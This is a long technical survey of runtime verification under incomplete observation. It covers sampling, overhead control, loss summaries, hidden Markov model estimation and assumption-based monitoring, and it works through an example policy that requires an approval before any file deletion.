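The safe period is often so short that polling adds more overhead than it removes. Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested programs from a real-time benchmark suite on a small embedded board, monitoring the two most heavily used variables in each. In the program minver, the monitor took 209,213 samples when nothing had changed, and the program took 1.33 times as long to run as it did with event-triggered monitoring.

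They therefore lengthen the period by adding instructions that copy some of the changes into a history, which the sampler reads when it next wakes. Choosing the fewest changes to store for a given period is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but a standard optimisation solver averaged 56 seconds on these benchmarks. With a period 100 times as long, the program lms needed 5,088 bits of history and its running time fell by 57 percent. The programs sqrt, select and qurt ran faster than with event-triggered monitoring.

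The history weakens both advantages of polling. The number of stored changes varies from one sample to the next, and in the program jfdctint this made the interruptions more uneven than with event-triggered monitoring. The number of changes inside a loop also has no fixed limit, so Bonakdarpour and colleagues used trial runs to estimate how often each loop would run and reserved memory accordingly. If a loop runs more often than estimated, the history can overflow, and the guarantee no longer holds.

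### Holding the overhead to a target

In Huang and colleagues' method, the user sets a target overhead, and a controller switches monitoring on and off to stay within it. If a program takes time R without monitoring and R + M with it, the overhead is o = M/R. The controller uses monitoring's share of the total running time, m = M/(R + M) = o/(1 + o), so a target overhead of 10 percent corresponds to a share of about 9.1 percent.

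They built two controllers. The global controller turns monitoring on or off for the whole program. The compiler makes two copies of each function, one with instrumentation and one without, and at each call the controller compares the monitoring overhead so far with the target. If the overhead is above the target, the program runs the copy without instrumentation.

The cascade controller gives each function or object a switch of its own. After each event, it turns monitoring off for

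d = p/m − (τ + p)

where τ is the time monitoring was on before the event arrived, p is the time spent processing the event and m is the target share. For example, if the target share is 10 percent, an event arrives after 2 microseconds and processing takes 1 microsecond, then monitoring stays off for 7 microseconds, and processing takes up one tenth of the 10-microsecond cycle. A second controller regularly reassigns the share that rarely active functions leave unused.

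Both controllers kept bzip2's overhead close to the target for targets from 10 to at least 100 percent. They could not meet much lower targets because the instrumented program ran 4 percent slower even with all monitoring off. An earlier version ran 23 percent slower, also with monitoring off, because it read the processor's clock at every function call, so Huang and colleagues moved the clock readings to a separate thread.

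The test application found the smallest and largest value of each integer variable. With an overhead target of 10 percent, the recorded range typically covered 90 percent or more of the true one. Most of the misses were in variables that rarely change. For the three variables with between 10 and 100 updates, the global controller's accuracy was zero, because the updates came during busy periods when monitoring was off. The cascade controller did better on variables with fewer than 100 updates and worse on those with more than a million. This matters for the approval policy, since a company may approve something once and delete thousands of files.

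A verdict remains sound if the missing events could not have changed it. Every recorded value occurred, so a recorded array index beyond the end of the array proves an error. But if all the recorded indices are within bounds, an error may still have occurred while monitoring was off.

A second application looks for memory that a program has reserved but not used for a long time. The risk here is the opposite, because a missed access would make memory in use appear idle and cause a false alarm. Huang and colleagues therefore place each large block of memory on its own hardware pages and protect those pages from access, rather than switching the monitor per function. The next access triggers a fault, which the monitor records before temporarily lifting the protection. The monitor reports memory as idle only if the protection has been on for the whole threshold period without a fault. These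 reports are sound, but the monitor can miss idle periods that overlap with times when the protection was off.

For the approval policy, a controller has to mark each period when monitoring was off, so that the monitor can return "?" or, as Bartocci and Grosu do, estimate a probability.

### Following some objects completely

Many requirements apply separately to each object of some kind, such as a file, a network connection or a block of memory. In *object sampling*, a monitor records all the events for some objects and none for the rest, instead of some of the events for every object. The memory monitor does a version of this by ignoring all blocks below 8 kilobytes. In the tests it still covered 75 percent of all blocks.

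Suppose each file needs its own approval before deletion, and the monitor follows each file with probability 0.1. The monitor has a complete record of every file it follows, so its verdict on that file is the same as with full monitoring. Object sampling therefore causes no false alarms, whereas sampling events at the same rate raised a false alarm in about 79 percent of compliant runs in the earlier example. However, object sampling misses violations on the files the monitor does not follow. If the program wrongly deletes 20 files, the monitor catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the program wrongly deletes one file, the probability is 10 percent.

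The guarantee depends on the monitor recording every event that affects an object it follows. If one approval can cover a whole folder, the monitor has to record that approval even though it names no particular file. The choice of which objects to follow must also not depend on events that the monitor may have missed.

QVM, by Arnold, Vechev and Yahav, is a system for finding defects in deployed software. Bartocci and Grosu list it among the methods that save time by sampling. METIS, by Allabadi and colleagues, limits how many monitors run at once. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* classes METIS as a method that can miss violations but raises no false alarms.

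Bodden and colleagues instead spread the instrumentation across a program's users, so each copy reports only part of the data. How well this works depends on whether the requirement can be split into parts that can be checked separately. A copy that reports only deletions can never reach a verdict on the approval policy, because an unreported approval could have come before any deletion.

Many events add no information. Kim, Dutta and Legunsen estimate in *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring* that more than 99.99 percent of events signalled during testing are redundant for finding bugs. In one case, the monitor received 260 million events that all checked the same logic. A monitor for the approval policy can switch off after the first approval or deletion.

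### Summaries in place of lost events

A monitor that skips events can still record some information about them with little overhead, such as how many it skipped. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer show in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* how to use such a *loss summary* optimally. They start from an ordinary finite-state monitor and a *loss model*, which lists the event sequences that each summary symbol can stand for.

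The new monitor does not list the possible traces. It keeps the set of states that the ordinary monitor could be in. When a symbol γ arrives, the monitor takes each state in the set, finds every state that any of γ's sequences could lead to from there, and collects the results into a new set:

S′ = { δ(q, x) : q ∈ S, x ∈ R⁻¹(γ) }

Here S is the current set, R⁻¹(γ) is the set of sequences that γ can stand for, and δ(q, x) is the state that the ordinary monitor reaches from q after reading x. Engineers can compute these steps before the run, so the monitor looks up only one table entry per symbol, however many sequences the symbol can stand for.

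The ordinary monitor for the approval policy has the states "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated", and begins in "not yet approved". Suppose it misses the first two events of a run, and the summary records that neither was a deletion. The state is still "not yet approved" if both were views, and "approved" if either was an approval. If the next event is a deletion, it changes "not yet approved" to "violated" and leaves "approved" unchanged. The monitor could then be in either "approved" or "violated", so the verdict is inconclusive. It stays inconclusive because no later event changes either state. The table compares other summaries of events missed at the start of a run, each followed by a recorded deletion.

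| Summary of the lost events | States possible after the gap | Verdict after the deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two events, no deletion | not yet approved, approved | inconclusive |
| One approval, no deletion | approved | true |
| No approval, no deletion | not yet approved | false |
| One approval, one deletion, order unknown | approved, violated | inconclusive |
| Two events of any kind | all three | inconclusive |

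For this policy, separate counts of approvals and deletions are much more useful than a total, because they leave the state uncertain only when both are above zero. Falzon, Bodden and Purandare used counts of this kind to compress event records for a slow network. Program analysis can also supply a summary without adding overhead during the run. If an engineer removes the instrumentation from a loop, the analysis can determine which states are possible after it, and a single symbol at the end of the loop then stands for all its events.

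The monitor is sound because the set always contains the ordinary monitor's actual state, and complete because every state in the set is reachable by some possible trace. It therefore returns "?" only when the possible traces give different verdicts. The step-by-step Kleene evaluation gave "?" for an approval and a view in unknown order, but both orders lead to "approved", so the set has one member and the verdict is true.

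Kushwaha and colleagues use the terms differently. They call a monitor without false alarms "complete", and they prove their monitor "optimal" only for reporting violations. Because they do not need a verdict of true, they merge any two sets that differ only in the "violated" state. For the approval policy, this would merge "approved" with "approved or violated", and the monitor could no longer tell true from inconclusive.

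The guarantee holds only if the trace marks each gap and the loss model covers what was lost. The model also treats each gap separately, so it cannot use a fact such as "the two gaps together contain one approval". A monitor with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which may be too many for a large requirement. Engineers can then replace some sets with supersets, which keeps the monitor sound but makes it return "?" more often.

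### How many violations the summaries catch

Kushwaha and colleagues tested the method on 26 rules for using Java's standard libraries, such as not changing a collection while a program is stepping through it. They generated 1,000 random traces for each length from 3 to 25 events. At each event, monitoring switched off with probability 0.1 or 0.3, for an average of 3 or 6 events, and they recorded only how many events were missed.

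With the lightest losses, the monitor processed 84.9 percent of the events on average. On traces of 5 to 10 events, it caught between 60 and 95 percent of violations, depending on the rule. With the heaviest losses, it processed 54.2 percent of the events and caught between 15 and 71 percent of violations. It caught at least 40 percent for 17 of the 26 rules. It raised no false alarms, as the proof guarantees.

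The differences between rules come partly from whether the monitor can recover after a gap. In the collection rule, a violation is an update followed by an attempt to read the next element. If the monitor records these two events in a row after a gap, it can report a violation regardless of what it missed. The approval policy has no such pair of events, and its monitor cannot recover.

These detection rates may not carry over to real programs, because every event was equally likely in the random traces, whereas real programs follow their rules most of the time. The simulation always kept the events that create an object, without which the monitor could not have followed the object. Kushwaha and colleagues counted the events processed but did not measure running time, so the experiment does not show how much overhead the summaries would save.

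## Estimating what happened in the gaps with a hidden Markov model

To compute the probability that a run with lost events complied with the approval policy, the first section assumed that events were independent and had fixed probabilities. In most programs, however, one event makes others more or less likely. For example, a rover that receives a command usually reports soon afterwards that the command succeeded. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) represents such dependencies with a hidden Markov model, then uses the model to fill the gaps and compute the probability that the run satisfied the requirement.

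### What the model contains

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) describes a system that is always in one of a finite number of states, which nobody observes directly. At each step the system emits one event at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It then moves to its next state at random, again with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Three sets of numbers define the model:

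- π(i) is the probability that the system starts in state i.
- A(i, j) is the probability that the next state is j if the current one is i.
- B(i, v) is the probability that the system emits event v in state i.

Stoller and colleagues use a rover as a small example. One state of the model always emits a command, and another always emits a dispatch, which reports that the rover has passed the command to an instrument. A third state emits a success with probability 0.97 and a failure with probability 0.03. The system moves from the dispatch state to the third state with probability 0.93. If the event after a dispatch is lost, the probability that it was a success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

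To learn a model, engineers run the program with full monitoring and collect complete traces. They choose the number of states, and an algorithm such as Baum–Welch searches for the probabilities that make those traces most likely. The algorithm improves an initial guess step by step, so it can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting the probabilities of impossible steps to zero. The learned states need not correspond to anything in the program's code. With only one state, learning is just counting how often each event occurs.

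### The forward algorithm

Suppose the monitor has received the events O₁ to Oₜ and we want to know which hidden state the system is in. With N states there are Nᵗ possible sequences of states, too many to list. The *forward algorithm* keeps one number per state instead. Let αₜ(j) be the probability that the first t events are O₁ to Oₜ and that the system is in state j when it emits the last of them. Then:

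α₁(j) = π(j) · B(j, O₁)

αₜ₊₁(j) = [ Σᵢ αₜ(i) · A(i, j) ] · B(j, Oₜ₊₁)

The sum in brackets adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in state j, and the last factor is the probability that the system emits the next event there. Dividing each αₜ(j) by the sum of αₜ over all states gives the probability of state j given the events received. The number of computation steps is proportional to N² × t.

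Stoller and colleagues extend the algorithm to pairs (j, n), where j is a hidden state and n is a state of the monitor for the requirement. Separate probabilities for j and n would lose the connection between them, because the events that move the monitor also carry information about the hidden state. Wilcox (2010), in *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems*, had already combined the two kinds of state to monitor a car's lane-keeping system. There, the requirement concerns physical conditions that no sensor measures directly, whereas Stoller and colleagues' requirements concern events that the monitor may have missed.

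If δ(m, v) is the state that the monitor reaches from m after event v, the update for an observed event v is:

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = [ Σ αₜ(i, m) · A(i, j) ] · B(j, v)

The sum runs over all hidden states i and all monitor states m with δ(m, v) = n. This is the ordinary forward algorithm with the added requirement that the monitor move from m to n on reading v.

For a lost event, the update has to allow for every event that the system could have emitted. Let p(j, m, n) be the probability that an event emitted in hidden state j moves the monitor from m to n, which is the sum of B(j, v) over all events v with δ(m, v) = n. The effect of a gap of ℓ events then builds up one event at a time:

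g₀(i, m, j, n) = 1 if i = j and m = n, and 0 otherwise

gₗ₊₁(i, m, j, n) = Σ gₗ(i, m, i′, m′) · A(i′, j) · p(j, m′, n), summed over all i′ and m′

Here the subscript l stands for the length ℓ, and gₗ(i, m, j, n) is the probability that the pair (i, m) becomes (j, n) during the gap. Often the length itself is uncertain. If L(ℓ) is the probability that the gap contains ℓ events, the update is:

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σ L(ℓ) · αₜ(i, m) · gₗ(i, m, j, n), summed over all ℓ, i and m

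If a gap's length is known, L gives that length probability 1 and only one term of the sum remains. If nothing marks the gaps, the monitor can assume a possible gap before the first event and after every event, with L(0) as the probability that nothing is missing there. The monitor still returns a probability in this case, but the result depends heavily on L.

At the end, the probability that the run satisfied the requirement is the sum of α over pairs whose monitor state is acceptable, divided by the sum over all pairs. This calculation treats the record as a finished run. A run that ends in "not yet approved" counts as satisfying the approval policy.

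### Two missing events before a deletion

The simplest model for the approval policy has one hidden state. In this example, the event probabilities are approve 0.2, delete 0.1 and other 0.7, and the record is a gap of two events followed by a deletion. The table gives α for each monitor state.

| After | Not yet approved | Approved | Violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One lost event | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
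| Two lost events | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| The recorded deletion | 0 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

The last step multiplies each entry by 0.1, the probability of a deletion, and the deletion moves the first column into "violated". Dividing the entries by their total, 0.1, gives a probability of 0.34 that the policy holds and 0.66 that the run violated it. If the gap were equally likely to contain zero, one or two events, the policy would hold with probability (0 + 0.2 + 0.34)/3 = 0.18.

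As the gap gets longer, the probability of compliance rises towards two thirds, which is the model's probability that an approval comes before a deletion. The record then has almost no effect on the estimate. The first section's figure for the same record was 0.84 because it was based on an approval probability of 0.7.

The recorded deletion gives information about the lost events when the model has two hidden states, but not when it has one. Suppose sessions are of two equally common kinds, and a session never changes kind. In the first kind, the probabilities are approve 0.35 and delete 0.05, and in the second they are approve 0.05 and delete 0.15. Averaged over all sessions, they are still approve 0.2 and delete 0.1.

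If we knew the session was of the first kind, the policy would hold with probability 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.56. For the second kind, the probability would be 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09. The two kinds are equally likely before the deletion arrives, but a deletion is three times as likely in the second kind, so observing it changes their probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75. The policy therefore holds with probability 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.09, or about 0.21.

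We can also pair the deletions with the approvals, so that the kind of session with many approvals has most of the deletions too.

| Model | First kind of session | Second kind of session | Policy holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | approve 0.2, delete 0.1 | none | 0.34 |
| Deletions mostly where approvals are rare | approve 0.35, delete 0.05 | approve 0.05, delete 0.15 | 0.21 |
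| Deletions mostly where approvals are common | approve 0.35, delete 0.15 | approve 0.05, delete 0.05 | 0.42 |

All three models have the same overall event frequencies, so event counts alone cannot distinguish them. The method needs complete traces for training because only whole sequences show which events tend to occur together.

### The rover experiment

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover mission. Every command had to eventually succeed, with no failure report before the success. A simulator produced 200 traces, with 200 commands and an average of 587 events per trace. About half of the traces satisfied the requirement. In the other half, about 30 percent of commands violated it, some with an explicit failure and some with no report at all.

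They specified the structure of a six-state HMM by hand, learned its probabilities from half of the traces and tested it on the other half. A second program imitated an overhead controller by replacing 47 percent of the events with gaps of known length.

To measure accuracy, they sorted the test traces into bins by computed probability and compared each bin's average probability with the fraction of its traces that satisfied the requirement. The average difference was 0.0205. For a monitor that ignored the gaps, it was 0.3135, about 15 times as large.

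The comparison is good evidence against ignoring gaps, but this measure tests only whether the probabilities are right on average. About half of the traces complied, so a monitor that returned 0.5 for every trace would put them all into one bin and score close to zero, without distinguishing one run from another.

The set-up also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The method tracks each command separately, so it must determine which command a lost event belonged to. Stoller and colleagues looked this up in the original traces, which a real monitor could not do, and left the problem to future work. The training and test traces came from the same simulator, and export restrictions prevented the use of real rover data.

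### Preparing the estimates in advance

They also ran the calculations after the traces were complete. During a run, the repeated matrix multiplications often require more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events, according to Bartocci and Grosu. If estimation and monitoring share a fixed time budget, more precise estimates leave less time for recording events and so create more gaps.

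In *Adaptive Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2012) do the calculations before the run. Starting from the initial probabilities, their program computes the result of every possible next event or gap, then the results that can follow each of those, and stores them all in a graph. During the run, the monitor only follows one arrow per event. Because the graph could grow without end, the program reuses an existing entry whenever the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the new entry add up to at most ε. With ε = 0.1, the graphs in their case study had between 11,622 and 33,234 entries.

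They argue that each reuse adds at most ε to the error, and that rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 never increases it. The claim about rescaling is not true in general. Suppose there are two hidden states, and the exact calculation gives the second a probability of 0.01 while the reused entry gives it 0. Then an event arrives that is 1,000 times as likely in the second state as in the first. If the hidden state doesn't change, the exact probability of the second state rises to about 0.91, but the reused entry still gives 0. A small error can become a large one when an unlikely event arrives, and violations often involve unlikely events.

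### Monitoring the riskiest objects more closely

The system can also use the estimates to divide monitoring time among objects. Bartocci and colleagues define an object's *criticality* as the inverse of the expected number of events before it violates the requirement. They compute these values in advance from the combined HMM and monitor, and the system gives more monitoring time to objects with higher criticality.

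Their case study was Btrfs, a file system in the Linux kernel. The requirement was that a thread hold an object's lock when it accesses the object's protected fields, except before it first acquires the lock. They learned a three-state HMM from 1,000 traces. During the run, the system monitored a random share of function calls. It also used the processor's debug registers, which can interrupt a program whenever it touches a chosen memory address, to track one object per thread completely, chosen either at random or by criticality.

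Bartocci and colleagues first tested the monitor on the normal file system, which had no violations, and counted the objects to which the monitor gave an error probability above 0.8. They then inserted a bug and measured how often the monitor gave the affected object a probability above 0.8.

| Calls monitored | Measure | No object followed | Random choice | Choice by criticality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
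| 50% | False alarms | 30.3 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 50% | Bug detected | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 75% | False alarms | 47 | 36 | 17 |
| 75% | Bug detected | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | False alarms | 5,502 | 5,606 | 5,449 |
| 85% | Bug detected | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Following one object completely greatly increased detection. Choosing that object by criticality increased it further at the two higher rates but did worse than a random choice at 50 percent. At 85 percent, the monitor missed fewer events but gave a high error probability to about 5,500 objects in a file system with no errors. Bartocci and colleagues had not yet found out why.

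Their criticality measure would not work for the approval policy, because it sets the expected distance to infinity whenever a violation is not certain to happen eventually. In the one-state model, a "not yet approved" run reaches a violation with probability one third, so its criticality is zero, the same as for an already approved run. The probability of a violation within the next few events would be a better measure. For the unapproved run, that probability is (1 − 0.7³)/3, or about 0.22, over the next three events.

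### Particle filtering

The graph method needs the possible distributions of gap lengths in advance, and its tables can take too much memory. In 2013, Bartocci and Grosu's group offered an alternative, which replaces the exact probabilities with a set of random samples, or *particles*. Each particle is a guess at the current state, and the share of particles in a state estimates its probability. In the basic version, three steps repeat:

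1. Each particle moves to a next state, drawn at random from the model's transition probabilities.
2. Each particle receives a weight, the probability of the observed event in its new state.
3. The program draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that guesses which fit the event multiply and the others die out.

Their version uses the observed event when it moves the particles and does not need to resample at every step. It also uses *peek events*, low-overhead readings of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. For example, if the program sets a flag once an approval has been given, reading the flag after the gap would show whether there had been an approval, but not whether a deletion came first.

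More particles give more accurate estimates but take more time and memory. In the example with 0.34, an estimate from 100 independent samples is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 1,000 samples by about 1.5. Unlikely states are harder to estimate. If a violation has probability 0.001, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of 100 particles represents it. Resampling cannot add it, because resampling only copies existing particles.

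This problem, *particle depletion*, is especially difficult in systems with many discrete modes, according to *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project page on work by A. Prasad Sistla, Miloš Žefran and others. Adding particles is the usual remedy, but it takes more time. Their method uses regularities in how the modes change to simplify the filter.

### False alarms, missed alarms and what a probability supports

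A probability lets an auditor weigh unnecessary investigations against missed violations. Suppose it takes one hour to investigate a deletion and ten hours to deal with a missed violation. Investigating then saves time on average whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 0.1. The auditor can also rank records by probability, or estimate that about 660 of 1,000 records like the one above contain violations. The auditor can do none of this with a verdict of "?". But a probability of 0.66 doesn't prove that any particular run broke the policy, so it is a poor basis for accusing somebody.

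Probabilities can also help with requirements that never get a definite verdict, such as "every request eventually gets a grant". Sistla and Srinivas, whose work Wilcox describes, monitor such requirements on systems modeled as HMMs, using counters and timeouts to predict whether a request will be granted. Wilcox objects that such a monitor can reject runs that have not violated the requirement, and prefers to rewrite the requirement with an explicit time limit.

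How far a monitor can reduce both kinds of error depends on how different correct and faulty runs look. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2015) study how to decide which of two known models produced a sequence of observations. They call the models distinguishable if the probability of a wrong answer can be made as small as desired, and show how to check this in polynomial time. One of their algorithms decides after a fixed number of observations but can wrongly choose either model, while the other can wrongly choose only one of them but has no fixed limit on the observations it may need.

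For example, a log might omit every approval. If the program deletes files at the same rate with and without approval, the two cases produce the same records and no monitor can tell them apart. If it deletes twice as often after an approval, a monitor can tell them apart given a long enough record.

Without a model of the particular system, probabilities do not appear to extend what monitors can check. In *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues define probabilistic versions of soundness and completeness, and find that monitors can check the same requirements under these definitions as under the standard ones.

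van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, look for a small finite automaton that raises an alarm exactly when the probability of danger is above a threshold. Such a monitor needs no probability calculations during the run. In their example, a car is on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road, and its sensor reads "icy" in both of the last two states. After "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or about 0.59. For a threshold of 1/4 and sequences of at most three readings, the correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row.

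Here a false alarm means an alarm on a sequence whose risk is below the threshold, and a missed alarm means no alarm on one whose risk is above it. A correct monitor can therefore still be wrong about the car. For example, the car is on the road in 9 out of 22 cases with "dry, icy, icy".

Checking whether a given automaton is correct is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Van der Maas and Junges turn the search for a missed or false alarm into a standard synthesis problem and use the results to correct a candidate automaton until no error remains. Their prototype produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² sequences, for models with thousands of states. The proof guarantees only that the monitor agrees with the HMM, which may not match the actual system.

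### When the model is wrong

Some events in a gap may have no sensible probability. In the example with two kinds of session, the fraction of each kind might depend on who is on duty. A *Markov decision process* includes both random steps and choices without probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) states that earlier methods based on HMMs do not allow such choices and do not give a conservative estimate of the risk. A conservative monitor would take the worst case over all choices. In the example, the probability of a violation is 0.44 for the first kind of session and 0.91 for the second, so the monitor would return 0.91 instead of the weighted average of 0.79. In *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (2025), Junges, Seshia and Torfah learn monitors for such models and report accurate results on benchmarks from autonomous systems.

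The probabilities in a learned model can also be wrong because the training data contained too few examples. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives each transition an interval instead of a single probability. The monitor computes the highest risk that any HMM within the intervals would give, which the paper shows takes polynomial time. If the true model lies within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than the true model would give.

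For the approval policy, suppose the data show only that an approval has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and a deletion has a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. After two lost events and a deletion, the probability of a violation is between 0.505 and 0.825, and the cautious monitor returns 0.825.

Skurka and colleagues compared ordinary and interval HMMs on simulated systems whose true models they knew. In a benchmark where one robot tracks another, the ordinary HMM underestimated the collision risk on almost half of the test sequences, though mostly by a small amount, while the interval HMM almost always overestimated it. In a benchmark they built to contain very rarely visited states, the ordinary HMM assigned a low risk to some high-risk sequences. The interval HMM assigned these sequences a high risk because its intervals for the rare states stayed wide.

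The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grows, provided that the model has the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner in a board-game benchmark, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk for some sequences. Intervals on the probabilities cannot correct for a missing state. In the session example, no one-state model can represent that a deletion makes one kind of session more likely, however wide its intervals are.

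The cautious estimates also take longer. For one robot benchmark, the interval monitor needed 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary HMM. The experiment on the largest benchmark did not finish within 12 hours, and on the second largest, all the methods gave results far from the true risk.

The meaning of the probability also depends on how a method treats the events after a gap. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a protocol is now in a given state from the probability that a particular sequence of messages occurred, including the lost ones. In its example, a rover acting autonomously misses one message from mission control. The message was a routine ping with probability 0.9, an order to go at maximum speed with 0.05, an order to stop with 0.03 and an order to go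 slowly with 0.02.

If the next message is "keep", which mission control never sends to an autonomous rover, the lost message must have been one of the three orders. When computing the probability of the current state, Ancona and colleagues give observed messages probability 1, so the probabilities of the three orders stay in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. The forward algorithm would also multiply each order's probability by the probability of a "keep" in the state that order leads to, which could change their ranking.

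## A machine with variables the monitor cannot see

A hidden Markov model needs a probability for everything the system might do. Engineers often lack these probabilities but know rules that the system follows, for example that a machine fills bottles only while its conveyor belt is still. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) uses such rules to reach definite verdicts about parts of a system that no sensor reports.

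Ordinary runtime verification treats the system as a black box, so a requirement can mention only what the monitor receives. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of an embedded device that can fail while booting. Nobody observes the failure directly, so an engineer might instead require an activity light to blink and then become steady within a certain time. This substitute relies on unstated assumptions, such as that the light works. In *assumption-based runtime verification*, the engineer writes the requirement about the boot itself and supplies the assumptions separately, as a model of the device.

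### A bottling line with a hidden fault

The main example in the paper is a simplified bottling line with three positions. The machine adds a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and a belt moves every bottle on by one position. The model has true-or-false variables for whether there is a bottle at each position, whether that bottle contains each ingredient, whether the belt is moving, and whether a fault is occurring. During a fault, any filling in progress fails, but the monitor cannot observe the fault variable. The requirement is that any bottle at position 2 contains both ingredients whenever the belt is still.

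In one run, a fault occurs at step 4 and the red filling fails. A monitor without the model returns false at step 10, after the bottle has reached position 2. A monitor with the model returns false at step 6, before the bottle has left position 0, because nothing further down the line can add the red ingredient. A separate process could then remove the bottle and save the remaining filling. Cimatti and colleagues found this run by using a model checker to search for a case where the model helps, so it shows that early detection is possible but not how often it happens.

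### Observations, assumptions and four verdicts

A *state* is an assignment of values to all the system's variables, and the *observables* are the variables that the monitor may receive. An observation is a logical formula over the observables. With observables p and q, the observation "p" means that p is true and q may be true or false, and the observation "true" means only that the system has taken a step. Since each observation can mention different variables, the set of visible variables can change during the run.

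The assumption K is a *fair transition system*. It consists of a condition on the first state, a rule for which states can follow which, and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often. It can be a detailed model of the machine or a single constraint. If μ is the sequence of observations so far, let L(K, μ) be the set of infinite runs of K that agree with every observation in μ. The verdict on a requirement is:

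- *true under the assumption*, if L(K, μ) is not empty and every run in it satisfies the requirement;
- *false under the assumption*, if L(K, μ) is not empty and every run in it violates the requirement;
- *out of model*, if L(K, μ) is empty;
- *unknown*, otherwise.

L(K, μ) is the set of possible traces from the first section, with the assumption made explicit. The fourth verdict covers the case where no possible trace is left, which the first section's definition did not handle. "Every possible trace satisfies the requirement" and "every possible trace violates it" are then both true, because no trace contradicts either. Leucker's earlier semantics for monitoring with a model left the verdict undefined here.

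Suppose the log for the approval policy omits approvals but contains deletions, views and each *unlock* of the file store. The model has a hidden variable, *approved*, which becomes true at the first approval and stays true. The policy is "whenever a deletion occurs, *approved* is true". Without further assumptions, the record "unlock, delete" is inconclusive, because an approval may or may not have come first. If an unlock can happen only after an approval, every run consistent with the record has an approval before the unlock, so the verdict is true. The monitor can return this verdict as soon as the unlock arrives, because one approval covers all later deletions.

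This rule can never establish a violation. If the record is "delete", an approval may still have occurred without an unlock, so the verdict is unknown. A verdict of false also requires the reverse rule, that every approval unlocks the store immediately. A deletion with no earlier unlock then proves that no approval came before it. Engineers call a system *diagnosable* if its observable behaviour always reveals a hidden fault within a finite time. An unapproved deletion is diagnosable with both rules but not with the first alone. Bollig's lecture notes cover diagnosis and monitoring together, along with *opacity*, the opposite aim of keeping an observer from ever being certain.

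### Two sets of states

The algorithm never lists the runs in L(K, μ). It works as follows:

1. It translates the requirement φ into an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying φ, and its negation ¬φ into a second automaton.
2. It combines each automaton with the model K. A combined state contains the system's variables and what the automaton still expects of the future.
3. It discards every combined state from which no fair run can continue.
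4. It keeps two sets, one for each automaton, of the combined states that the system could be in now.
5. At each observation, it replaces each set with the possible next states that agree with the observation.

The verdict depends only on which sets are empty. If neither is empty, some compatible runs satisfy φ and others violate it, so the verdict is unknown. If only the set for ¬φ is empty, the verdict is true. If only the set for φ is empty, the verdict is false. If both are empty, the record is out of model.

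The table follows the approval policy with the unlock rule but without the reverse rule. The last column gives the verdict of a second monitor whose model lacks the unlock rule.

| Observation | States for φ | States for ¬φ | Verdict | Verdict without the unlock rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| view | approved, not approved | not approved | unknown | unknown |
| unlock | approved | none | true | unknown |
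| delete | approved | none | true | unknown |
| a reading that *approved* is false | none | none | out of model | false |

After the view, the set for ¬φ contains the state where nobody has approved anything and an unapproved deletion is still to come. The unlock rules out this state because *approved* must now be true. Step 3 has already discarded every state in which *approved* is true and a violation is still to come, because *approved* never becomes false again.

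Kushwaha and colleagues' monitor for lossy streams also tracked a set of states, but those were states of the monitor alone, while these include the system's hidden variables. Cimatti and colleagues store the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of logical formulas. The time to process each observation does not depend on the length of the record. They prove that the algorithm computes exactly the verdict defined above, so in this report's terms the monitor is complete, and it is sound as long as the assumption is true.

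### When the assumption is false

Suppose an administrator can unlock the store without an approval, does so, and deletes some files. The record is "unlock, delete", and the monitor wrongly returns true. No later unlock, deletion or view can correct the verdict, because the model allows these events in any order. The monitor can detect the error only if it receives an observation that the model rules out. In the last row of the table, somebody checks the approval register and finds no approvals. Both sets become empty, and the verdict changes from true to out of model.

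By then somebody may have acted on the earlier verdict. An out-of-model verdict also does not show which rule is wrong or whether the system broke the policy. In this case the system did break it. An approval never lapses, so if *approved* is false now, it was false at the deletion, and the monitor without the unlock rule returns false. Running both monitors on the same record would reveal the violation and the faulty rule.

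Adding rules to the model can change a verdict only from unknown to true or false, or from any of these three to out of model. Each added rule could itself be false. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) calls the models assumptions because a complex physical system may not behave as its model does.

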